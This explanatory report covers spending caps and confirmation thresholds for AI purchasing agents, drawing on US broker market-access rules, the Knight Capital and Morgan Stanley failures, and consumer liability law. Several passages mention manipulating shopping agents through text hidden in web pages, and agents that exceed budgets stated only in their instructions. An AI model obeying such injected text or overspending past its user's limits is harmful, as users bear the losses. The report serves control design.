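# Spending caps, credit limits and human confirmation thresholds for AI purchasing agents

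## How an AI agent pays, and where a limit can stop it

An AI purchasing agent is software that chooses goods or services and starts payment for a user, the person or firm whose money it spends. It is built on a language model, a program that generates text. Developers can connect the model to a browser, a shop or a payment service so that the text it generates places an order.

An agent can place orders faster than a person can read them, so users, banks and card companies limit what it may spend. They cap each purchase and the total, and require a person to approve any purchase above a set value. Stock trading raised a similar problem earlier. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule requires US brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange.

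### From instruction to delivery

For example, a small firm might use an agent to buy office supplies. The agent may spend at most $200 on one purchase and $1,000 in a calendar month, and it must ask a human before any purchase above $100. The office manager tells the agent that the printer is low on toner and asks it to order more at a decent price.

The agent first works out which cartridge fits the printer and how many to buy. It searches several shops, compares prices and delivery times, puts a cartridge in a basket, enters the address and payment details, and submits the order. Later it may track the parcel or arrange a return. The manager's one-sentence request leaves the agent to decide what to buy, from which shop, at what price and when to pay.

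In their International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) call this a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". They add that a language model samples its output from a range of probable continuations, so identical instructions can lead to different results. Given the manager's sentence, the agent might buy an $84 cartridge on Monday and a $130 twin pack on Tuesday.

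A subscription leaves much less undecided than a purchase by an agent. The user agrees once to a named seller, a product and usually a price, and the seller then initiates each charge on schedule. With a saved card, the shop keeps the number on file, but the user still chooses the goods and places the order. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues make the same distinction in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, where they describe both agents and autopay as automation but say that only agents make decisions in pursuit of a goal.

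This difference affects which controls are useful. Visa offers two services that let cardholders see where their card is on file for recurring payments and stop a charge, and these cover 2 billion card credentials, according to Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). They suit a cardholder who already has a relationship with the seller. But an agent may buy from a seller the user has never heard of, so the amount is often the easiest thing to set in advance.

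### One card payment, step by step

Suppose the agent picks a cartridge that costs $84 including delivery and pays by card. The payment follows the usual card route, described in the Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* and Payment Expert's *Four party card model explained* (2026), except that an agent starts it. A limit could block the payment at any of six points.

1. The user gives the agent a means of payment. This may be an ordinary card number, a virtual card (a card number without a physical card, issued with its own limits and easily cancelled) or a payment token (a substitute for a card number that works only for a stated agent, merchant or purpose). The user can limit the agent here by handing over something that is good for only a small amount.
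2. The agent fills in the checkout and sends the payment. The firm can write a limit into the agent's instructions. It can also put a check into the software that carries out the agent's payment commands, so that an order over $200 never leaves the firm.
3. The merchant totals the order and collects the payment details. It can turn an order down, for instance because it does not recognize the agent. It does not know the firm's budget unless something that arrives with the order states it.
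4. The payment processor, which handles card payments for the merchant, sends the amount and the card details onward. It can block a payment that looks fraudulent, but it works for the seller's side and has no view of the buyer's budget either.
5. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the request to the issuer. Networks do not issue cards or lend money, but they can run checks of their own. Visa's documentation for developers describes a register of agents, purchase instructions that the consumer has approved, and a check of the agent's digital signature when the agent asks for a payment credential.
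6. The issuer, the bank or company that provides the card, checks whether enough funds or credit are available and approves or declines the charge. This yes or no is the authorization. It travels back along the same route to the merchant.

The issuer's authorization is the last point at which a limit can stop a payment. *How CAS Works*, the U.S. Treasury's description of how federal agencies accept cards, separates authorization from clearing and settlement, the later stage when the banks reconcile their records and the money moves. For the agencies, that stage ends the next day. The merchant may have shipped the goods by then, and a firm that regrets the purchase has to ask for a cancellation or refund, or dispute the charge.

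No single point has all the information. The issuer sees an $84 charge from a named shop, but usually not that it was for a cartridge, and certainly not the manager's instruction. The firm's own software has the instruction and the basket, but no record of other charges to the same card unless someone supplies them.

### The kinds of limit

The office agent has one limit of each common kind:

- A per-purchase cap is the largest amount allowed in one transaction. Here it is $200.
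- An aggregate cap is the largest total allowed over several transactions, usually within a period. Here it is $1,000 per calendar month.
- A confirmation threshold is the value above which a purchase waits for a human's approval. Here it is $100.

They interact as follows.

| Purchase | Already spent this month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, $84 | $300 | Goes through without a question |
| Desk lamp, $140 | $300 | Waits for a human |
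| Chair, $240 | $300 | Fails, even if a human would approve it: above the per-purchase cap |
| Paper, $90 | $950 | Fails: the month's total would reach $1,040 |

The threshold does not reduce the firm's maximum monthly loss, because the agent could spend the whole $1,000 on ten orders of exactly $100 without needing anyone's approval.

Whether a limit holds depends on where it is set. Code enforces a hard limit, and the agent cannot change or skip it. An advisory limit is one the user tells the agent about and trusts it to respect. A spending cap, credit limit or confirmation threshold can be either. If a manager writes "ask me above $100" in the agent's instructions, the threshold is advisory. If the payment software holds every order above $100 until a person presses a button, the threshold is hard, as long as the agent cannot edit that software or press the button itself.

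Davidovic and Tourpe argue for hard limits. They divide agent payments into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets what the user wants. The second authorizes the payment, and the third settles it. They say variable, probabilistic reasoning belongs in the first layer. The second should apply fixed rules, and a proposal that breaks one should fail or go back to the agent for revision. They present this as a design principle and don't claim that all existing systems work this way. The argument for it is that if an agent can respond differently to the same instruction, it may not always follow an instruction not to overspend.

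### Purchases with the user present and in the user's absence

A user who approves a purchase on the spot sees the basket, the shop and the price before committing the money. When the user is absent, nobody checks these details, so the rules the user set beforehand have to control the purchase. The office agent makes both kinds of purchase, separated by the $100 threshold. The card networks' agent programs can record either kind of permission in a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user allows.

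A human still usually approves each purchase an AI agent makes. Mastercard's May 2026 report *Encoding trust* describes six stages of autonomy, from fixed rules to machines that trade with one another. It places today's market largely at the third stage, where the agent prepares a complete order and a human authorizes the payment. At the next stage, the human approves a set of conditions instead of each purchase. In a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries that Mastercard cites, only 9% were open to an agent that buys independently within guardrails they set.

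Agents also make up a small share of global e-commerce, which Mastercard puts at about 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. These figures come from a vendor, Presenc AI, and are best treated as rough estimates. If they are right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase.

Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September 2026 that people use AI to shop but do not yet let agents control payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). In October he told investors that agentic commerce remains "very small in the big scheme" of Visa's operations, according to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). His caution is more credible because he has good reason to promote the business. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year and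 did not disclose how many of them AI agents had started.

The infrastructure is further along than its use. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners live in October and expected to double that number within months. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 but had scaled it back by March 2026, after merchants complained that too few shoppers completed a purchase. Visa expects payments between businesses, especially automatic invoice payments, to be among the first uses to be adopted commercially, so firms' agents may well get real spending power before most households' agents do.

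### What the limits are there to contain

Money can be misspent or stolen in four ways: the agent misunderstands its instructions, it gets stuck repeating a purchase, someone manipulates it through text it reads, or someone steals credentials. The limits work better against some of these than others.

Misunderstanding is the most ordinary of the four, and the only one with a good recent measurement. In November 2026, Visa (2026) published a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times. The models had to find out through conversation what a customer needed, then buy the right product, or buy nothing if no product fitted. They passed 57.2% of runs overall, with the best model passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. The models still bought something in 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs.

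Some of those purchases may have been right, because a model also failed if it bought without uncovering all the customer's requirements. The benchmark also does not yet cover checkout and payment. Still, it shows why a cap is a poor way to catch wrong purchases. An $84 cartridge for the wrong printer passes all three of the office agent's limits, which only keep the mistake small.

Repeated purchases are a different problem, because each one may look sensible. Suppose the shop's confirmation page fails to load, and the agent assumes the order failed and reorders once a minute. Without an aggregate cap, the firm would buy 60 cartridges for $5,040 in an hour. The per-purchase cap and the confirmation threshold would let every order through, because $84 is below both. The aggregate cap would stop the twelfth order if there was no earlier spending that month, leaving the firm with 11 cartridges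 and a bill of $924.

An agent also reads product pages, reviews and messages from sellers, some of which may contain text meant to steer it. Mastercard cites a viral video in which someone manipulates a shopping agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. The video illustrates the weakness of advisory limits, because text that can get an agent to accept a price may also get it to ignore its instructions. One video doesn't show how often this happens. A hard cap of $200 would have blocked the purchase at $400 but not at $95.

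A thief who has copied a card number or payment token can spend without going through the agent, so checks in the firm's own software won't stop the charges. The issuer or the network has to enforce the limit, or it has to be built into the token. If the issuer enforces the office agent's two caps, the thief can still take what remains of the month's $1,000, in charges of up to $200 each. The $100 threshold helps only if the issuer also holds larger charges until someone at the firm approves them. Mastercard expects attackers to target the agent's permission to pay as well, through forged instructions, overly broad permissions and tokens that can be abused over a long period.

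## How brokers must limit automated orders before they reach the market

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010 because some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. The rule requires automatic checks that reject any electronic order that would take the customer or the broker over a limit. It contains no dollar figures, so each broker chooses its own limits and must be able to justify them.

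### Orders that bypassed the broker

Only a registered broker can be a member of a US stock exchange, so a fund has to trade there through a member. Each order carries a code that identifies the member, and the member is legally responsible for all trading under that code.

By 2010 many large customers ran their own trading software and wanted as direct a connection to the exchange as possible, because it made trading faster and cheaper and helped keep their strategies private. The SEC (2010) distinguished two arrangements when it adopted the rule. With direct market access, the customer's orders passed through the broker's systems on the way to the exchange, while with sponsored access they went straight to the exchange under the broker's identifying code. Some brokers offered sponsored access with no checks, known as "naked" access, and relied on the customer's assurance that it had its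 own controls. Such a broker might not know what a customer was trading until afterwards.

The SEC calculated that malfunctioning trading software could send $720 million worth of orders in two minutes. Such software could place more than 1,000 orders a second. If it kept repeating an order for 300 shares at $20, worth $6,000 each time, it could send 120,000 orders in those two minutes.

The SEC also cited the crash of May 6, 2010, as an example of how fast markets could move. Prices fell more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. The SEC did not blame naked access for the crash, and it had already proposed the rule in January.

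Nearly all commenters supported the proposal's aim, but some argued that exchanges were better placed to run the checks, because an exchange could treat every order on its market alike. The SEC gave the duty to brokers, who bear the immediate financial risk. Brokers can also track a customer's total orders more easily, since one exchange does not normally know what a customer has sent to another.

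Commenters also disputed the cost. The SEC expected the rule to apply to about 1,375 brokers and estimated that the average broker would need 150 hours of initial technical work. One commenter said outside vendors' services would cost over $1 million a year, and another said the necessary systems would cost over $2 million. The SEC replied that its averages were low because most brokers already had nearly all the controls they needed.

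### What the rule requires

The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to limit total financial exposure, with a credit threshold for a customer and a capital threshold for the broker's own trading. Where appropriate, the broker must also set finer limits, for example by industry or by security. A customer with a $5 million limit might be allowed no more than $1 million in any one stock. Some commenters found "where appropriate" too vague, but the SEC kept it and left brokers to decide whether their business called for finer limits.

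The other kind of control blocks orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of line or they seem to be duplicates. The SEC gave the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000, so a limit on total value would not tell them apart, but a check against the current market price would.

Duplicates are harder to recognize because an active trader may send the same order many times on purpose. The SEC told brokers to consider the type of customer, its trading patterns and its past orders when deciding what to block.

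Brokers also need controls for legal compliance. They must block trades in securities that a customer may not trade, let only approved people use the trading systems, and make sure surveillance staff immediately receive a report of each completed trade.

All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker's staff must be able to monitor them in real time, and nobody else may decide to change them. The broker can buy software from another company or use an exchange's tools if the supplier is independent of the customer and the broker examines the tools itself. A customer may add stricter limits, but the broker cannot rely on them, because the SEC did not want customers to police themselves.

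The one exception is that a broker whose customer is another broker can hand over some of the legal checks to that broker by written contract, if that broker knows the final customer better. It can never hand over the credit and capital limits, as SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014).

The staff also ruled out "chase and cancel", a method some systems used that let an order over the limit reach the exchange and immediately sent a cancellation after it. The order could execute before the cancellation arrives. The check must be automatic and must happen before the order reaches the exchange. The staff made an exception for orders that people handle entirely by hand, such as one that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on a paper ticket and trades in person.

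At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work and document the review. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

### Counting a customer's exposure

A credit limit works like a balance that falls as the customer sends orders. Some of the day's orders have executed, meaning that the trade has happened. Others are open: they are at the exchange but nobody has yet taken the other side. When a new order arrives, the broker's system adds all three amounts and compares the total with the limit:

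executed orders + open orders + new order ≤ limit

Suppose a customer has a limit of $5 million. It has bought $2.6 million of shares today and has open orders to buy another $1.5 million. It now tries to buy 20,000 shares at $50, which is $1 million. The total would be $5.1 million, so the system rejects the order.

One commenter wanted the SEC to let brokers count only executed orders. The customer in the example would then have used $2.6 million of its limit, and the new order would go through. The SEC refused, because software can send many orders before the first trades show up in the broker's records. But it accepted that traders using some strategies place many orders and expect only a few to execute, so counting every open order in full would greatly overstate the risk. A broker may therefore discount open orders by the likelihood that they will execute, if it has a reasonable model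 for estimating that likelihood.

If the model predicts that 40% of the customer's open orders will execute, by value, the result changes:

| | Open orders counted in full | Open orders counted at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Executed orders | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Open orders | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
| New order | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | $5.1 million | $4.2 million |
| Decision at a $5 million limit | Reject | Accept |

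Because of the discount, the customer can exceed its limit. If every open order executes, it will have bought $5.1 million of shares, which is $100,000 over the limit. This is most likely when prices drop sharply, because many orders to buy at a lower price may then execute together. The SEC requires brokers that use such models to keep checking their accuracy and adjust them. It also suggested an early warning when a customer gets close to its limit.

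Brokers also have to decide how to measure a customer's trading against a limit. The SEC's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley & Co. LLC* (2014) describes three daily measures that the firm's electronic trading desk used: the number of shares, the net value (purchases minus sales) and the gross value (purchases plus sales). A customer that buys $3 million of shares and sells $2 million has a net value of $1 million and a gross value of $5 million. A net limit can therefore allow a very large volume of trading, as long as purchases and sales roughly balance.

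Counting orders against a customer's limit is harder when the customer trades in several places. A broker with one central system can deduct every order from the same balance, but one that relies on separate controls at each exchange can split the limit among them. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1,000,000 limit and access to five exchanges gets $200,000 at each. The total can never exceed $1,000,000, but the broker may not move an unused part of the limit from one exchange to another, so a $300,000 order at one exchange would fail even if the customer had not traded anywhere else that day.

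The balance covers only securities orders sent to exchanges and alternative trading systems, which are trading venues outside the exchanges. According to the SEC staff, a broker does not have to deduct a customer's futures orders, for example. It should still consider all the customer's trading when it sets the limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure in August 2012 shows the risk of having a limit but not connecting it to the system that sends orders. The broker accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares and had been subject to the rule for about a year.

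Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012, it installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

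The old function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders and could not detect when to stop.

While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million.

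The unwanted trades collected in an account with a position limit of $2 million. Knight had not linked this account to any automatic control on the firm's total exposure, so the router kept sending orders after the account had passed its limit. Knight also had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these did not count open orders. Its price check did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

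A working limit could have stopped Knight's orders quickly. Knight built up $6.65 billion in positions over 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in the first second. A sensible limit for the whole firm would have been much higher, but even a $500 million limit would have stopped the orders in under three and a half minutes.

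Knight relied on people to watch its positions instead. Its main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. It did not raise an alarm or display the limits, so the people watching had to remember them. Senior staff noticed the large positions when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, and the old function started on those too.

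Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders.

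Knight's annual compliance review in 2011 did not uncover the weakness either. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate for 2012 was also defective because it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first case under the rule. The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and had already given Knight a far stronger reason to connect its limits.

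### Justifying a limit and raising it for a day

A limit built into order entry can still be too high to be useful. The SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a figure, how that figure meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it checks that the figure is still appropriate. The broker should look into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and record its reasoning.

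Past use can help a broker set a customer's limit. Some firms periodically conduct a credit or capital utilization review, comparing a customer's limit with the amount the customer has actually used. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, described this practice in *Market Access Controls*, part of its 2017 examination findings. If a customer with a $5 million limit has never used more than $1.8 million in a day, the broker might lower the limit to $2.5 million or record why the customer needs more.

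Brokers have good reason to examine a customer's finances as well as its past use of its limit, because past use shows how high a limit the customer needs but gives little indication of how much it could afford to lose. A broker that looked only at use would keep raising the limit of a customer that traded more each month, even if the customer's finances were getting worse.

FINRA found that one firm had no data to support its limits. The firm had given individual trader accounts at an affiliated broker hundreds of millions of dollars of buying power each, and several billion dollars in total. Another firm's order-size check blocked only orders above 500% of a security's average daily trading volume, which FINRA considered unreasonable.

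Customers sometimes have a good reason to exceed their usual limit. When the companies in a stock index change, for example, funds that track the index may have to trade much more than usual. The SEC staff allow a broker to raise a limit after a customer has reached it if the broker first considers whether the increase is appropriate, follows its own supervisory procedures and records the reasons. FINRA recommends that firms specify who can approve an increase and that they restore the original limit afterwards. Some firms automate this reset, and FINRA advises them to test that it works.

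Morgan Stanley's experience shows how an approval procedure can fail even when staff follow it. On October 25, 2012, David Miller, an employee of the broker Rochdale Securities, ordered 1,625,000 Apple shares for almost $1 billion, when his customer had supposedly asked for 1,625. The SEC found that Miller did this deliberately, hoping to share in the profit if Apple's price rose, and later pretended it was a mistake.

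Morgan Stanley handled about $525 million of these purchases. Rochdale's limit there was $200 million, a default that Morgan Stanley had assigned in 2009. It was a hard limit, so the orders could not go through unless someone raised it. Staff raised it to $500 million at 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at 3:23 p.m.

Each increase needed one supervisor to enter it and another to confirm it, but Morgan Stanley's written procedures gave them no criteria for deciding. Both times, the recorded reason was "trading style", an option from a drop-down menu. Miller had not asked for the increases. The Morgan Stanley employee who dealt with him saw that his orders would exceed the limit, asked him whether they were a mistake, and requested the increases herself when he said they were not. Asking him might have caught a typing error, but it could not protect against fraud by Miller himself.

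Morgan Stanley also had soft limits on single orders. A soft limit holds an order and alerts an employee, who can release or reject it. Miller's orders set off 20 of these alerts, 19 of them because an order was over $10 million. Staff released the order within seconds each time, in one case after nine seconds.

When Apple's price fell, Rochdale lost about $5.3 million. That left it without enough capital to keep trading, and it closed around February 2013. Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty. The SEC noted that Morgan Stanley had produced no record of ever refusing to raise a limit when a customer's order exceeded it.

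### What FINRA still finds

More than a decade after Knight, brokers still get these basics wrong. FINRA describes the problems it sees in its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*. The *Market Access Rule* chapter in the 2026 edition, published in December 2025, lists nearly the same problems as the 2025 edition. FINRA does not give the number of firms behind each finding, so the lists show that the problems persist but not how common they are.

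Both reports describe limits that are unreasonable for the firm's business and limits that the firm cannot justify with documents. Some firms change limits during the day without requiring approval or recording a reason, and some have no procedure for ending temporary increases. A temporary increase that nobody reverses becomes the customer's new limit without the review that a permanent change should have.

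Some firms also rely too much on separate control systems and fail to consider a customer's activity as a whole. FINRA explained in 2017 that this can accidentally multiply a customer's limit, because the customer may have several accounts, user names or trading platforms, each with its own limit. If a broker gives each of four accounts a $5 million limit and never checks the total, the customer can reach $20 million.

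FINRA also found problems with reliance on outside vendors in both years. The rule allows a broker to use a vendor's tools, but FINRA found firms that did not understand how the tools worked or had not examined them properly. Some let a trading venue set their financial limits. In 2017, FINRA found firms that were not sure what their limits were and could not monitor how much they had used during the day.

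The 2025 report described alternative trading systems that set limits for firms' bond orders. The 2026 report also covers exchanges and is no longer confined to bonds. It adds market maker peg orders to its examples of orders that firms had wrongly left out of their checks for mistakes. These changes may reflect new cases or just more complete wording.

In 2017, FINRA found that some firms' soft blocks on bond orders gave a warning but did not stop orders that exceeded a required limit. One firm's system let a customer enter one more order over the limit before the hard block took effect. FINRA now recommends hard blocks for limits on bond orders. Where firms use soft blocks, it wants them to give staff written steps, record the reason for each order staff release, and have a supervisor separately review those reasons. Morgan Stanley's staff had no such guidance when they released Miller's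 orders.

In February 2026 the broker Instinet agreed to pay $1.2 million in fines, without admitting or denying findings that included a coding fault in its controls on clients' total credit limits (FINRA, 2026). The controls did not stop an order that took a client over its limit if an Instinet trader sent it manually to a particular trading venue with instructions for allocating the shares among accounts. A test using only ordinary automated orders would have missed the fault. Much of the case concerned poor surveillance for market manipulation, so the fine does not show how seriously FINRA took the failures in the credit limits.

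## What carries over from brokers to purchasing agents, and who bears the loss

A broker's checks serve the same basic purpose as the limits on a purchasing agent. But some of those checks work less well for purchases, because brokers handle standardized securities with public prices, while an office agent may buy anything a shop sells.

| Stock trading | Purchasing agent | How well it carries over |
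|---|---|---|
| Broker | Issuer or wallet provider | Well, for payments that pass through it |
| Order | Payment request | Partly, because the request rarely lists the goods |
| Customer credit threshold | Aggregate cap | Well, but purchases do not offset each other |
| Order-size check | Per-purchase cap | Partly, because there is often no market price to compare |
| Duplicate-order check | Duplicate-payment check | Partly, because repeats can be intentional in both cases |

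A wallet provider is a company that stores a user's cards or money and makes payments from them. Like a broker, a wallet provider or card issuer can block whatever passes through it, but it can't see payments made through other companies. If the office agent has a card from a bank and a wallet from another company, each capped at $1,000 a month, it can spend $2,000 a month.

A stock order names the security and the number of shares, so the broker can check exactly what the customer wants to trade. A card issuer rarely sees which goods are being bought, so it can enforce the office's $200 cap but not a ban on buying furniture at a shop that also sells toner.

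A broker's credit threshold protects the broker from customers who cannot pay, while an aggregate cap protects users from their own agents. A card's credit limit is closer to the broker's threshold. An issuer might lend the firm up to $15,000 because it expects the firm to repay that much, but that limit would not keep the agent within a $1,000 monthly cap.

Unwanted shares are also easier to get rid of than unwanted goods. Knight Capital lost about 7% of the value of its accidental positions, because it could close them by trading. A firm with 11 surplus cartridges gets its money back only if the shop accepts returns, so it could lose nearly everything it spends by mistake. An aggregate cap is therefore easier to interpret than a broker's limit, because a cap of $1,000 a month is roughly the most the firm can lose in a month.

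Refunds make it slightly harder to count spending against a cap. If each refund restores the agent's allowance, an agent that keeps buying and returning goods could make any number of purchases and run up return costs. A broker that limits only net trading has the same problem.

The per-purchase cap loses the most effectiveness in the move from shares to goods. If a share trades at $50, a broker can reject an order to buy it at $80. But a cartridge has different prices in different shops, and a custom print job has no market price. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) describes a retailer that mistakenly lists a product at far too high a price, an error a person would notice but an agent might not. A $200 cap would stop an $84 cartridge listed at $840, but not the same cartridge listed at $184. For goods it buys regularly, the firm could also block any price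 more than 25% above the last one it paid.

Duplicate orders are hard to judge in both settings. Two $84 charges from one shop on the same day may mean that the agent retried an order that had already gone through, or that the office bought toner for two printers. The firm's own software can tell these cases apart more easily than the issuer can, because it can number each of the manager's requests and refuse to pay twice under the same number.

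### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

The SEC's requirement that brokers control their own checks carries over best because it does not depend on market prices or resale. The same mistake or manipulation that makes an agent overspend could also make it ignore or change a limit it can access.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies this principle to computing costs by limiting tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and its provider usually charges for. It cites a case from late 2025 in which two agents spent 11 days asking each other for clarification. The team running them had set no budget and found out from a $47,000 bill.

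Ye and Tan distinguish soft enforcement, in which the agent is told how much of its budget remains, from hard enforcement, in which a separate program counts consumption and stops the agent. These correspond to advisory and hard limits on spending. They note earlier research in which language models often exceeded a tight token budget stated only in their instructions.

In one experiment, agents attempted 70 programming problems with and without limits. The limited agents had 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision for each problem, and received updates on their token use. The others had six rounds and no token limit. The limits cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

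Fewer rounds and the budget updates probably caused most of the saving. The limited agents used far less than 50,000 tokens on average, so this does not show that the hard token limit caused it.

Ye and Tan tested the hard limit more directly by having teams of three agents research 50 topics. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, or 40% too many, before the monitor stopped it. The monitor received the token count for each model call only after the call had finished, so it could block the next call but not the one that exceeded the budget.

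A purchase limit can avoid this weakness because the price is normally known before payment. The payment software can compare an order for $240 with the $200 cap and block it. A system that let the payment through and then requested a refund would repeat the "chase and cancel" method that SEC staff ruled out for brokers.

The agent must also be unable to spend money without going through the check. An agent that has the full card number can enter it on a shop's checkout page and bypass the firm's payment software. The firm then needs to have the card issuer enforce the cap or keep the number where the agent cannot read it.

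### Limits that exist only on paper

A limit can appear in the settings without any code that enforces it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found this in their own software, which runs an agent repeatedly until a separate check accepts its work or the agent reaches a limit. All 69 tasks they had written for the software included a time limit in their settings. The software displayed the limit before each run and recorded it afterwards, but checked the elapsed time against it only between attempts. One task with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds in a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

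The time limit for 65 of the 69 tasks was also too short, at 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. Nobody noticed because the limit wasn't enforced and their tests used a simple program that finished an attempt in 0.4 seconds. When they timed real agents, the median attempt took 48 seconds. Similarly, a firm that sets a $200 purchase cap but doesn't enforce it might not notice that a routine order costs $230.

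Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest asking about every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" For the office agent, one test would submit an order for $201 and confirm that the payment software blocks it. The firm would then switch off the cap and check that the test fails. If it still passes, something else blocked the order, or the test never reached the payment software.

They also found checks that relied on information from the thing being checked. One check required every approval to include a reason, but it used the approval's own code to decide whether the reason was blank, so an approval without a reason could pass. A spending check has the same flaw if it relies on the price the agent reports, because the agent might report $84 for a basket that costs $184. The check should use the amount in the payment.

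These findings come from one team's software, so they do not show how common such faults are. But Knight had a similar gap between a stated limit and the system that should have enforced it, which suggests that the problem is not confined to small projects.

### No equivalent legal duty

The law requires brokers to set limits because unchecked orders can use up a broker's capital and disrupt the market. An agent that overspends mainly harms its user, and lawmakers have not given issuers or agent providers a comparable duty. As of November 2026, the US, the EU and the UK had no law in force specifically for purchases by agents, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells tools for handling payment disputes. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would be the first.

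The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026), based partly on a symposium of banks, technology companies and consumer advocates, reports that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents. General laws still apply, so a provider that advertised a $200 cap and did not enforce it might face a claim for deceiving consumers. But laws against deception do not require providers to offer a cap.

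The closest equivalent to the SEC's rule for brokers is a private rule from Visa. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let users pay through agents to register with it, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user has allowed, and keep records. This resembles the broker's duty to block orders over a limit, but the user chooses the limit, whereas the SEC requires the broker to choose a reasonable figure and be able to justify it. Visa's rule also covers only payments on its own network.

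Outside supervision is also weaker for AI purchasing agents than for brokers. FINRA examines brokers' controls and publishes the faults it finds. Bank regulators examine banks regularly, but, as the Consumer Bankers Association points out, AI developers generally face action only after something has gone wrong.

State money transmitter laws in the US may discourage agent providers from enforcing limits. These laws require a license for companies that receive or control other people's money in order to send it on. Klungness and colleagues warn that a platform able to pause or redirect payments may attract closer scrutiny under these laws, even if it has this power only to prevent fraud or losses. A provider that only carries out payments the user has already approved is less likely to need a license. Getting licensed across the country can take two years and cost $1 million or more, according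 to the Consumer Bankers Association, so a small provider may prefer to leave hard limits to the issuer.

### Overspending with a debit card

In the US, who pays for an agent's overspending depends mainly on whether the payment was authorized, meaning that the user permitted it, not that the issuer approved the charge.

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A consumer who promptly reports an unauthorized payment normally loses at most $50, but one who delays can lose $500 or more. According to *§ 1005.2 Definitions* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the regulation, a payment is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

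A consumer who gives a debit card to a relative or coworker is "fully liable" if that person spends more than agreed. The liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account; telling only the person is not enough. By the same logic, a consumer who stops using an agent should notify the bank as well as the agent's provider.

The comment is about people, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to software. Goodwin considers it largely settled that users who give their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what that party does with them, unless the users had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether giving an agent access counts as authorization.

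For ordinary overspending, the wording of Regulation E supports Goodwin's view. Suppose a consumer gives an agent a debit card number and a limit of $200, and the agent buys a chair for $600. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization, so the agent is not one. If the agent is just the consumer's tool, the consumer made the payment and pays the full $600. The consumer also pays the full amount if the company behind the agent made the payment, because the consumer gave that company the card.

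A payment is unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the card from the consumer by fraud or robbery. This rule covers a thief who tricks a consumer into revealing a card number. It is less clear whether the rule covers a seller who manipulates the agent into overpaying by hiding text on a web page, because the seller never obtained the card from the consumer.

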